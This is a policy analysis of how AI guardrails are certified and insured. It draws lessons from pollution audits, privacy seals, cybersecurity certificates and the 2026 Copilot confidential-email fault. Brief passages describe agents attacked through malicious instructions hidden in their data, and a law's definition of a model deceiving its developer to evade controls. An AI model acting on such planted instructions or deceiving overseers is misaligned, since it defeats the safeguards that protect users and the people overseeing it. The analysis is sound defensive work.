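Some policymakers would rather build these conditions into a licence. The state would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI has republished, traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the laboratories do, that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, and that private verifiers could update their tests much faster.

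Several American legislatures have taken up the idea. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them will help a company defend itself in court but won't protect it completely. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this session.

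AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these plans. Competition among verifiers might then lower standards. Suppose one of five licensed verifiers rejects 30% of applicants and the other four each reject 5%. A developer with a doubtful product will avoid the strict verifier, which must relax its standards or lose business. The state could withdraw lenient verifiers' licences, but it would first have to notice that their certificates were too generous, and serious failures may be rare or take years to appear.

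Legal protection makes the conflict of interest worse. If a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, a person harmed by the product may have nobody to sue, and the developer has more to gain from a lenient verifier. Connecticut's version is safer because a court can still find that a certified company was careless. Assigning verifiers to developers, instead of letting developers choose, would deal with the conflict more directly. Developers would lose some of the benefits of competition, such as the freedom to leave a slow or incompetent verifier, though they could keep the right to switch once.

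Another objection is cost. Desai warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller firms. A $150,000 audit would take 0.3% of a company's revenue if it had sales of $50 million, but 15% if it had sales of $1 million. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering only the largest developers. But many guardrail vendors are small, and a weak guardrail from a small vendor can do as much harm to its customers as one from Amazon. A cheaper option would be to vary the depth of the audit according to how the guardrail is used, so that a small vendor would pay for a full audit only if it sold to hospitals or banks.

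### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers stand to lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. AIUC relies on the same incentive, but only for agents whose makers choose to buy a policy. If every developer had to buy insurance, an insurer could choose and pay the evaluator and would want an accurate report more than a flattering one.

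The main difficulty is setting the price. Suppose insurers have covered AI developers for a combined 100 years (20 developers for five years each, for example) without a major claim. They can be 95% confident only that a developer's annual chance of a major claim is below about 3%. On a policy that pays $50 million, the expected yearly cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.5 million. This range holds only if the developers' risks are independent and stay the same from year to year, but many developers use similar methods and their products change quickly. An insurer with so little loss data may charge too much, exclude the worst risks or refuse cover.

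Insurers can start with low limits and raise them as they learn, but a policy that pays at most $10 million gives an insurer little reason to investigate a failure that might cost $10 billion. A state could require higher limits and cover the largest losses itself, though taxpayers would then bear the part of the risk that worries people most. Cost would also be a problem for small vendors, because a careful insurer has to inspect a product before it can price the risk.

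Liability insurance also covers only what the insured company legally owes. If a contract caps what Microsoft owes the furniture shop at a year's fees, Microsoft's insurer can lose no more than that. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little for most business buyers unless the law or the contract also changed. It could do more for people outside the contract, such as a customer whom the chatbot falsely accuses of fraud, because the cap does not bind them.

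### What would carry over to a guardrail

The furniture shop could not learn from a favourable METR report on Anthropic whether its chatbot's guardrail works. METR studies the company's models and procedures, while the shop needs to know how one product behaves at the shop's own settings, in its customers' languages and with its refund tool connected. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use. A laboratory could pass all these assessments and still supply a filter that blocks too many honest customers.

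Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months of work, more than a shop could afford for a chatbot, but buyers could share the cost. If 1,000 of a vendor's customers each paid $200, they would have $200,000 for a test that the vendor neither chose nor paid for. The evaluator could test the guardrail at two or three common settings, publish detection and false-alarm rates for each, and repeat the test after major updates. Each customer would then only have to check its own unusual features, such as a refund tool or a specialist vocabulary.

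Many of the laboratories' contract terms would suit such a test with little change. The evaluator could list the information the vendor refused to provide, mark each redaction and explain how it affected the conclusions. It could publish the overall rates immediately but wait a fixed period, say 90 days, before describing any successful attacks, to give the vendor time for repairs.

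## Older certification schemes: who pays the auditor and what certificates change

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether guardrail auditors report more honestly when the vendor neither chooses nor pays them, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in India. Other researchers have measured how websites and chemical companies behaved after joining certification schemes. The results are mostly discouraging for schemes with weak checks. The reported results for two cybersecurity schemes are far better, but they rest on weaker comparisons.

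### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The written safeguards are strong. Auditors must requalify every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose the right to conduct audits.

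The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the prices were consistent with this. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. An auditor who charged the going rate and took every measurement would have lost money.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories, mostly textile mills, around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for two years.

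The new system assigned each factory a random auditor, whom the factory had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, who never audited these factories, then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

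Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports in both groups with an independent measurement.

The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. If factories had been aiming just below the limit, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. Many auditors had evidently made up passing numbers that were high enough to look plausible.

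The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. The percentages below come from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | about 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

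Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. A regulator that replaced its worst auditors without changing the terms they worked on might therefore have seen the replacements report the same way.

### What happened to the pollution

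About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

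The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It rose so little because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator's habits probably explain this, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

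The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also note that two years is a short time, and that the staff who repeated the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers introduced their changes together, and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If someone checked their work but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And if auditors were assigned at random but paid too little, they would still have to skip measurements.

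Two findings give some evidence about the individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at factories under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, against a falling trend. Auditors at factories under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise visit to one of their clients. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise these changes, so something else that happened at the same time may explain them.

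The Gujarat experiment therefore supports the whole package of changes much more than any one of them, and its results don't show how much a change in payment achieves on its own. METR, for example, takes no payment from the AI laboratories it assesses, but the laboratories still choose it and nobody routinely repeats its work.

### TRUSTe and the trouble with easy certificates

A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. TRUSTe, an American organisation, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

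The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal.

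| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, which suggests the difference wasn't just because certified sites tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test.

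Economists call this *adverse selection*. Suppose 900 of 1,000 websites are honest and 100 are not. Customers already trust most of the honest sites, so only 5% of those apply for a seal. Dishonest sites have more to gain from looking honest, so 20% of them apply. The certifier receives 45 honest applicants and 20 dishonest ones. If it turns away only two of the dishonest applicants, 18 of its 63 certified sites (29%) are dishonest, compared with 9% of the sites without a seal. If it turns away 18, only 2 of its 47 certified sites (4%) are dishonest, compared with 10% of the rest. Certified sites can therefore be more or less likely to be honest than other sites, depending on how well the certifier checks applicants.

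TRUSTe's checks appear to have been weak. It relied mainly on applicants' own statements, and Edelman cites a report that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it granted a certificate.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own conditions. This may be why its members did better, but three untrustworthy sites are too few to be sure. If its members had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and there would still have been a roughly 7% chance of finding three or fewer. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though this could also be due to chance. The stricter process was also slow,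 and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants on average did not earn a certificate, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, the process improved some websites, but a comparison with uncertified sites wouldn't reveal this because a site can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe also had a fair point about scope. Its standards concerned informed choice over personal data, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. A buyer might similarly take a SOC 2 report as evidence that a guardrail works.

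Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose ratings gave consumers an alternative to seals. This is a conflict of interest. Readers can redo the main comparison from the published counts, but they can't easily check SiteAdvisor's verdicts on individual sites.

### Chemical companies that marked their own progress

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Its trade association required members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the results, signed by their chief executives, to the association. The association did not require outside verification and had not expelled any member for falling short.

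King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies had reported to the US government. It weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Some of the likely reasons are respectable. Large, well-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, and companies with poor records could learn a lot from the others. But membership also made poor performers harder to tell apart from everyone else.

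The members then improved more slowly than non-members in the simplest comparison. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second method could use only companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from about 130 in 1990 to about 160 in 1996. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

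Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member of Responsible Care could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that others had done at least as well. Similarly, if a vendor's guardrail catches more attacks a year after certification, the buyer should ask how much uncertified guardrails improved in that year.

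The programme may have helped in ways this study could not detect. Non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme turned public attention towards them. Emissions are only one part of safety, and the study did not examine accidents or injuries. Because facilities reported their own emissions, members that measured more carefully would have looked dirtier than they were.

The industry later tightened the scheme. A defender of Responsible Care said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the scheme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that a federal report credited his and Lenox's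 research with helping to improve Responsible Care. The 1987–1996 results are therefore evidence about self-assessment without penalties and can't be used to judge the later version.

### Cyber Essentials and careful customers

Supporters of certification can cite much better figures from cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that sets out five kinds of basic technical protection. For the standard certificate, an organisation answers questions about its own systems and a certification body verifies the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

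DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) repeats a figure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, that organisations with the certificate make 80% fewer insurance claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. The data are from 2022, and the figure had risen a year later. In a speech published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim, and that the government could "now prove" the scheme worked. NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) also gives the 92% figure. Neither the speech nor the review names the insurer or gives the number of claims.

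Comparing holders of the same policy is sensible because it prevents differences in cover from distorting the result, but it doesn't make the two groups equally careful. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in early 2024. Such a small minority could easily differ from everyone else.

Certified organisations could make far fewer claims than others even if certification prevented none, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified organisations are careful, compared with 20% of the others, the certified group would have a claim rate of 1.9%, which is 77% lower than the others' 8.2%.

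Even with the tenfold difference this example assumes between careful and careless organisations, selection could produce a gap of at most 90%. Selection alone may therefore not explain the whole 92%, unless organisations differ even more. DSIT also cites direct evidence that the protections work. In a 2015 study, they dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. But a buyer still needs to know whether the certificate caused organisations to adopt protections they would otherwise have lacked.

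DSIT's evaluation gives some reason to doubt that certification always led organisations to adopt the protections. Pye Tait, the consultancy DSIT hired for the work, surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Holders rated their worry about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. They also said they would very likely have adopted the protections without the scheme. The evaluation notes that these organisations may have been more inclined towards security to begin with, though it also suggests that some were overconfident.

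The minister also said that organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, published the same day, only 8% of holders said they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too difficult to tell. The minister may have had other data, but the survey offers little support for this claim.

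The most common main reason for first getting a certificate, given by 35% of holders, was that a government contract required it. These organisations had less choice, so they are less likely to be unusually careful. The government may be able to get a much better estimate of the certificate's effect by comparing their claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that never bid for such contracts.

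### HITRUST's 99.62%

HITRUST, an American company that certifies information security, makes an even stronger claim. According to its *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of the environments it certifies (the systems that a certificate covers) did not report a breach in 2025. HITRUST contrasts this with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had experienced a breach.

HITRUST counts certified environments over one year, while the surveys count whole companies, and some appear to include any breach in a company's past. One of the surveys, by the British government, also counts attacks, and another covered only companies with revenue above $1 billion. Counting companies instead of environments could by itself explain the gap. A large company with 130 separate environments, each with HITRUST's 0.38% chance of a breach, would have about a 39% chance of at least one breach in a year.

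HITRUST adds that none of the 50 largest health data breaches reported to the US government in 2025 happened in an environment it had certified. This is a better comparison because an outside body collected the reports, but its value depends on what share of the environments at risk HITRUST had certified. If that share were 2% and certification had no effect, we would expect one of the 50 breaches to have happened in a certified environment, and there would be a 36% chance of finding none.

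HITRUST deserves credit for measuring outcomes at all. Its contracts require certified organisations to report breaches, and its staff search public sources for unreported ones. Assessors must also ask about breaches a year after HITRUST issues its most demanding certificate. A guardrail certifier could copy all of this. But HITRUST both sells the certificates and counts the breaches, and a customer may be slow to report a breach to its certifier.

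Selection is also a problem here. An organisation must reach a minimum score in every part of the assessment to earn a certificate, so the figures exclude the weakest applicants. A certificate should screen them out for buyers, who mainly want to know which suppliers are safe, but this screening doesn't show that certification made anyone safer.

The scores could help answer that question. The pass mark for HITRUST's most demanding certificate is 62 in each part. Organisations whose weakest score was 60 are probably very similar to those whose weakest was 64, except that only the second group got the certificate. If the second group had far fewer breaches over the next two years, it would be hard to explain the difference by saying that better-run organisations seek certification. To make this comparison, HITRUST would need to track breaches at applicants that failed, perhaps by making breach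 reporting a condition of applying.

### What Boeing's case adds

Critics of AI self-certification often cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* notes that the American aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety oversight to Boeing, whose employees acted as the regulator's representatives. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigations found that Boeing had withheld important information about new flight control software from the regulator and from pilots. The aircraft was grounded for 20 months, and Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion in settlements. Forum AI, which works on AI evaluation and would gain from demand for it, concludes that self-certification fails when commercial pressure is strong enough. The case shows that a regulator's name on a certificate means less if the maker's employees did the checking. Estimating how often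 delegation fails would require a comparison with other aircraft that went through the same process safely. Most guardrail vendors are also in a different position from Boeing, because no regulator delegates oversight to them and their failures rarely lead to the months of investigation that follow a crash.

### From factories to guardrails

Like Gujarat's factories, guardrail vendors can choose and pay their own examiners, so the same package of random assignment, fixed pay and repeat tests might help. The fee would have to cover the cost of testing, since auditors in Gujarat cut corners when it didn't.

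A repeat measurement of a guardrail would be harder to interpret. In Gujarat, the second team usually measured the same chimney or outlet with the same equipment about ten days after the auditor. Rerunning a few thousand prompts through a guardrail also costs little, but the guardrail may have changed between tests. Suppose a tester reports a detection rate of 80% on 3 March, the vendor updates the filter on 8 March, and a second team finds 74% on 13 March. Nobody could tell whether the tester had exaggerated or the filter had got worse. The vendor could solve this by keeping the old version available for a month. The second team would then test the old version to check the tester's result and the new one to check whether the published figure still held.

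The two teams' honest results could also differ by chance, by about six points if each team used 300 fresh prompts and the true rate was 80%. A scheme that paid testers for accuracy would therefore need to average over many tests before cutting anyone's fee, as the researchers in Gujarat did across pollutants and factories.

A bigger obstacle is that a guardrail's behaviour depends on each customer's settings, whereas a factory's waste water has the same effect on a river whoever measures it. The furniture shop might learn little about its own chatbot from a repeat test at the vendor's recommended settings, even if that test confirmed that the original tester was honest.

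Gujarat's auditors also had legal limits to measure against, whereas guardrails have no agreed minimum detection rate. A simple pass mark might not be desirable anyway, because the auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit. Publishing the detection rate and false-alarm rate instead would give a tester less reason to adjust a result so that it passes.

The factories cut pollution because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. No authority imposes similar penalties on vendors whose filters miss too much. For honest test results to improve guardrails, buyers would have to act on them by switching vendors or claiming refunds under contracts that guaranteed a measured rate. Buyers might react only to the very worst results, like Gujarat's regulator, in which case mediocre guardrails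 would not improve.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified vendors would not reliably show whether certified guardrails lead to fewer deployment incidents, because it would have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figures. A group of large buyers could avoid this problem by copying the design of the Gujarat experiment. If 200 of their vendors agreed to take part, the group could randomly choose 100 to receive assigned testers in the first year and leave the other 100 until the second. Differences between vendors that seek certificates and those that don't would then be unlikely to explain any difference in incidents during the first year.

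## AI deployment incidents: whether vendor assurance reduces them

No published study appears to have compared incident rates for AI products with and without vendor self-certification, or for products certified by their vendor and those certified by an outside party. Buyers who want to know whether assurance makes deployments safer have to rely on laboratory tests and incident records. One of the better-documented incidents is a fault in early 2026 that let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise confidential emails.

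### Blocking, preventing and certifying

It is well established that guardrails block harmful items in tests, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set, but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a public test in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in their data. It wrongly blocked about a tenth of the harmless items in each. Meta built the model to recognise harmful content, and this ability only partly carries over to detecting an agent that is breaking its instructions. Faulkner and colleagues found that their three guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of harmful items on average, and they warn that test scores may be a poor guide to performance in production.

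Whether guardrails reduce incidents in use is much less certain. A block prevents an incident only if the message would otherwise have done harm and the attacker doesn't succeed some other way. *AIR* (2026), which comes closest to an experiment, describes a system that writes a new guardrail rule after each incident so that an agent will not repeat it. On 100 sampled tasks for a coding agent, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third, by which time the system had written nine rules. But the risky tasks resembled one another, which makes them easier to write rules for than the varied requests of a real company.

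*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) surveys 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. Its researchers judged that layered safeguards would have fully prevented 40 of them and lessened another 11. They were arguing for such safeguards, and knowing how each incident happened makes prevention look easier than it would have been at the time. They present the survey as evidence of a pattern, not as causal proof for every case.

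There is no direct evidence that certifying a guardrail reduces incidents further. The nearest study is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). It examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for signs of the monitoring and reporting that the EU's AI Act and two other frameworks call for. Companies had found only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

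Of the 24 incidents that companies found themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance. They also applied the rule to incidents from as early as 2020, although the EU adopted the act in 2024. They warn that well-run companies may be more likely to monitor their products, and that incidents companies fix quietly rarely reach the database. Even without these problems, a sample of only failures could not show whether monitored products fail less often, and the researchers did not examine certificates.

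### The Copilot email fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. A company can label an email "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, a guardrail that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. According to Microsoft's documentation, a labelled email may still appear among an answer's sources, but Copilot does not use its contents.

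In early 2026, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to a Microsoft advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders seem to have been unaffected. The advisory, as quoted by Windows Central, acknowledged that Copilot was summarising emails even where customers had both a label and a DLP policy in place.

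Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, 13 days before Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. According to a log of Microsoft's alerts cited in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the company had found the cause and begun to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the issue. The alert was worded so blandly that it drew little attention until the news site BleepingComputer covered the fault about two weeks later. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February.

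It remains unclear whether the fault began on 21 January or was only noticed then. Microsoft's notices also left out how many customers and emails were involved. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, which sets an upper limit on the number of paid users affected but is little help in estimating how many had a labelled email in the wrong folder.

The harm may have been small. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the emails were in their authors' own folders and Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is asking. But some companies might have written the rule to keep certain material away from AI altogether, and for them it failed. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". That can be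 true only in the sense that the customers' rules were still on file, since Copilot wasn't following them. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any information had left the affected organisations.

Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros, pointed out that Sent Items is an obvious place to test such a rule, because confidential messages end up there. After Microsoft had repaired the fault for his account, he labelled a single email about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. A company that ran this test in every mail folder once a week would have had a good chance of catching the fault early, with only a few minutes' work.

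### What Copilot's certificates covered

Copilot was well supplied with assurance when the rule failed.

| Document | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | March 2025, renewed in 2026 | How Microsoft manages its AI work |
| SOC 2 Type 1 audits | Reported August 2025 | Whether controls are suitably designed on a given date |
| CSA STAR for AI Level 2 | November 2025 | The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, plus questionnaires that Microsoft completed |

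The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate came from Mastermind, an outside certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, according to Bell (2025) in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, so it was full third-party certification. The scope listed in Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* includes both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the product that failed. But the audit examines the management system behind these products, so an auditor could complete it without testing how Copilot Chat handles a labelled email in the Sent Items folder.

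The overview lists Purview, the software in which customers write DLP rules, separately as a supporting service. Two audits could easily both miss a fault at the point where Copilot reads a Purview rule. Microsoft also tells customers who want their own set-up certified that they must hire an assessor. That advice is reasonable, but this fault was in Microsoft's code rather than a customer's set-up.

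Neither of the other two documents provided a closer check. Type 1 reports, unlike Type 2 reports, don't assess whether controls worked over time. A Microsoft employee posting as georgerozo (2025) wrote in *Staying Ahead of Compliance* that Type 2 coverage of Copilot was planned for 2026. A Type 2 audit might have checked a sample of code changes to see whether engineers had tested them. For the STAR award, the Cloud Security Alliance checked that the questionnaires were complete, clear and mature in their approach to governance, according to Vaiti (2025) in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*.

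Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Microsoft renewed Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditor recorded no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. An auditor of a management system might regard a fault that the company logged, diagnosed within hours and repaired as a sign that the system works, or might ask why Microsoft's tests missed the Sent Items folder and why the alert took 13 days. Help Net Security's report doesn't date the audit or mention the fault, so readers can't tell whether the auditor considered it.

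None of this shows that assurance is useless. As with LiteLLM, the certificate was in force during the failure but did not cause it. Microsoft's management system may have prevented many other faults, which would have gone unreported because they never happened. Even if it prevented nine out of ten, the tenth would look like this one. The case supports a narrower criticism, that a buyer who took the certificate as evidence that the DLP rule worked was relying on a check the certificate did not include.

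The fault also illustrates how surveys done with hindsight could overestimate what a safeguard would have prevented. A researcher who coded it using the approach in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* might well conclude that a rule against processing labelled emails would have prevented it, but the affected customers already had that rule.

### What incident records leave out

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI failures and classifies each event. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) briefly summarises the event and lists the industries and people affected and the type of harm. An AI system wrote the summary and the explanation of the classification, which describe "unauthorized access to private emails" as a violation of privacy rights. The summary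 omits Microsoft's account that users saw only what they were already allowed to see. A count of privacy violations based on such entries would therefore depend on how an AI system interpreted news reports.

The AI Incident Database held 1,365 records when Mumtaz and colleagues used it. It lists each incident's sector, technology, severity, place and date, and how the incident came to light. Vendors' own notices can be more exact about the technical cause, as Microsoft's was about the two folders, but the vendor decides how much else to disclose.

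These sources are useful for learning how AI products fail, but much less useful for learning how often, because they don't record how many deployments were at risk. For example, a database might list 30 incidents in a year for a guardrail used by 15,000 businesses and 10 for one used by 1,000. The first guardrail has three times as many incidents, but its yearly rate is 0.2%, compared with 1% for the second. Popular products also attract more journalists, so their failures are more likely to be reported.

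Public incident records rarely include the guardrail's settings, so a researcher cannot tell whether a filter failed or the buyer had switched it off. They also leave out near misses. If a guardrail stops 500 attempts to extract customer data and misses one, the public record will contain only the one it missed.

Cases that look alike can have different causes. In December 2026 Fortune covered a viral joke about Copilot revealing layoff plans. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports security experts' warning that Copilot shows employees only what they have permission to see, but that they may have permission to see a great deal. An employee who finds a layoff list this way has exposed a mistake in the employer's permissions, which better code from Microsoft would not necessarily fix. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis published an attack on the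 consumer version of Copilot that needed one click from the victim. Microsoft patched the weakness, and TechInformed's account does not mention any actual victims. Counting an employer's mistake, a researcher's demonstration and the email fault together as "Copilot data leaks" would not help in judging any one safeguard.

### Reporting laws written for catastrophes

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the two best-known American laws on AI incidents have another purpose. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

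*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines such an incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its internal parameters. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

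None of these descriptions covers the Copilot fault, the furniture shop's invented refund policy, or a chatbot that falsely accused a customer of fraud. The narrow definition makes sense for an emergency office, which has little use for thousands of reports about refunds, but it means SB 53 will produce almost no data on ordinary AI failures in business.

New York's RAISE Act probably won't either. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It requires faster reports, within 72 hours, but legislators dropped a third-party audit requirement from the final text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes.

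Reports under both laws must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a model's internal use. Neither law requires them to include the number of deployments at risk or the safeguard that failed. The individual reports are also exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Researchers would not be able to match these totals to particular products or certificates.

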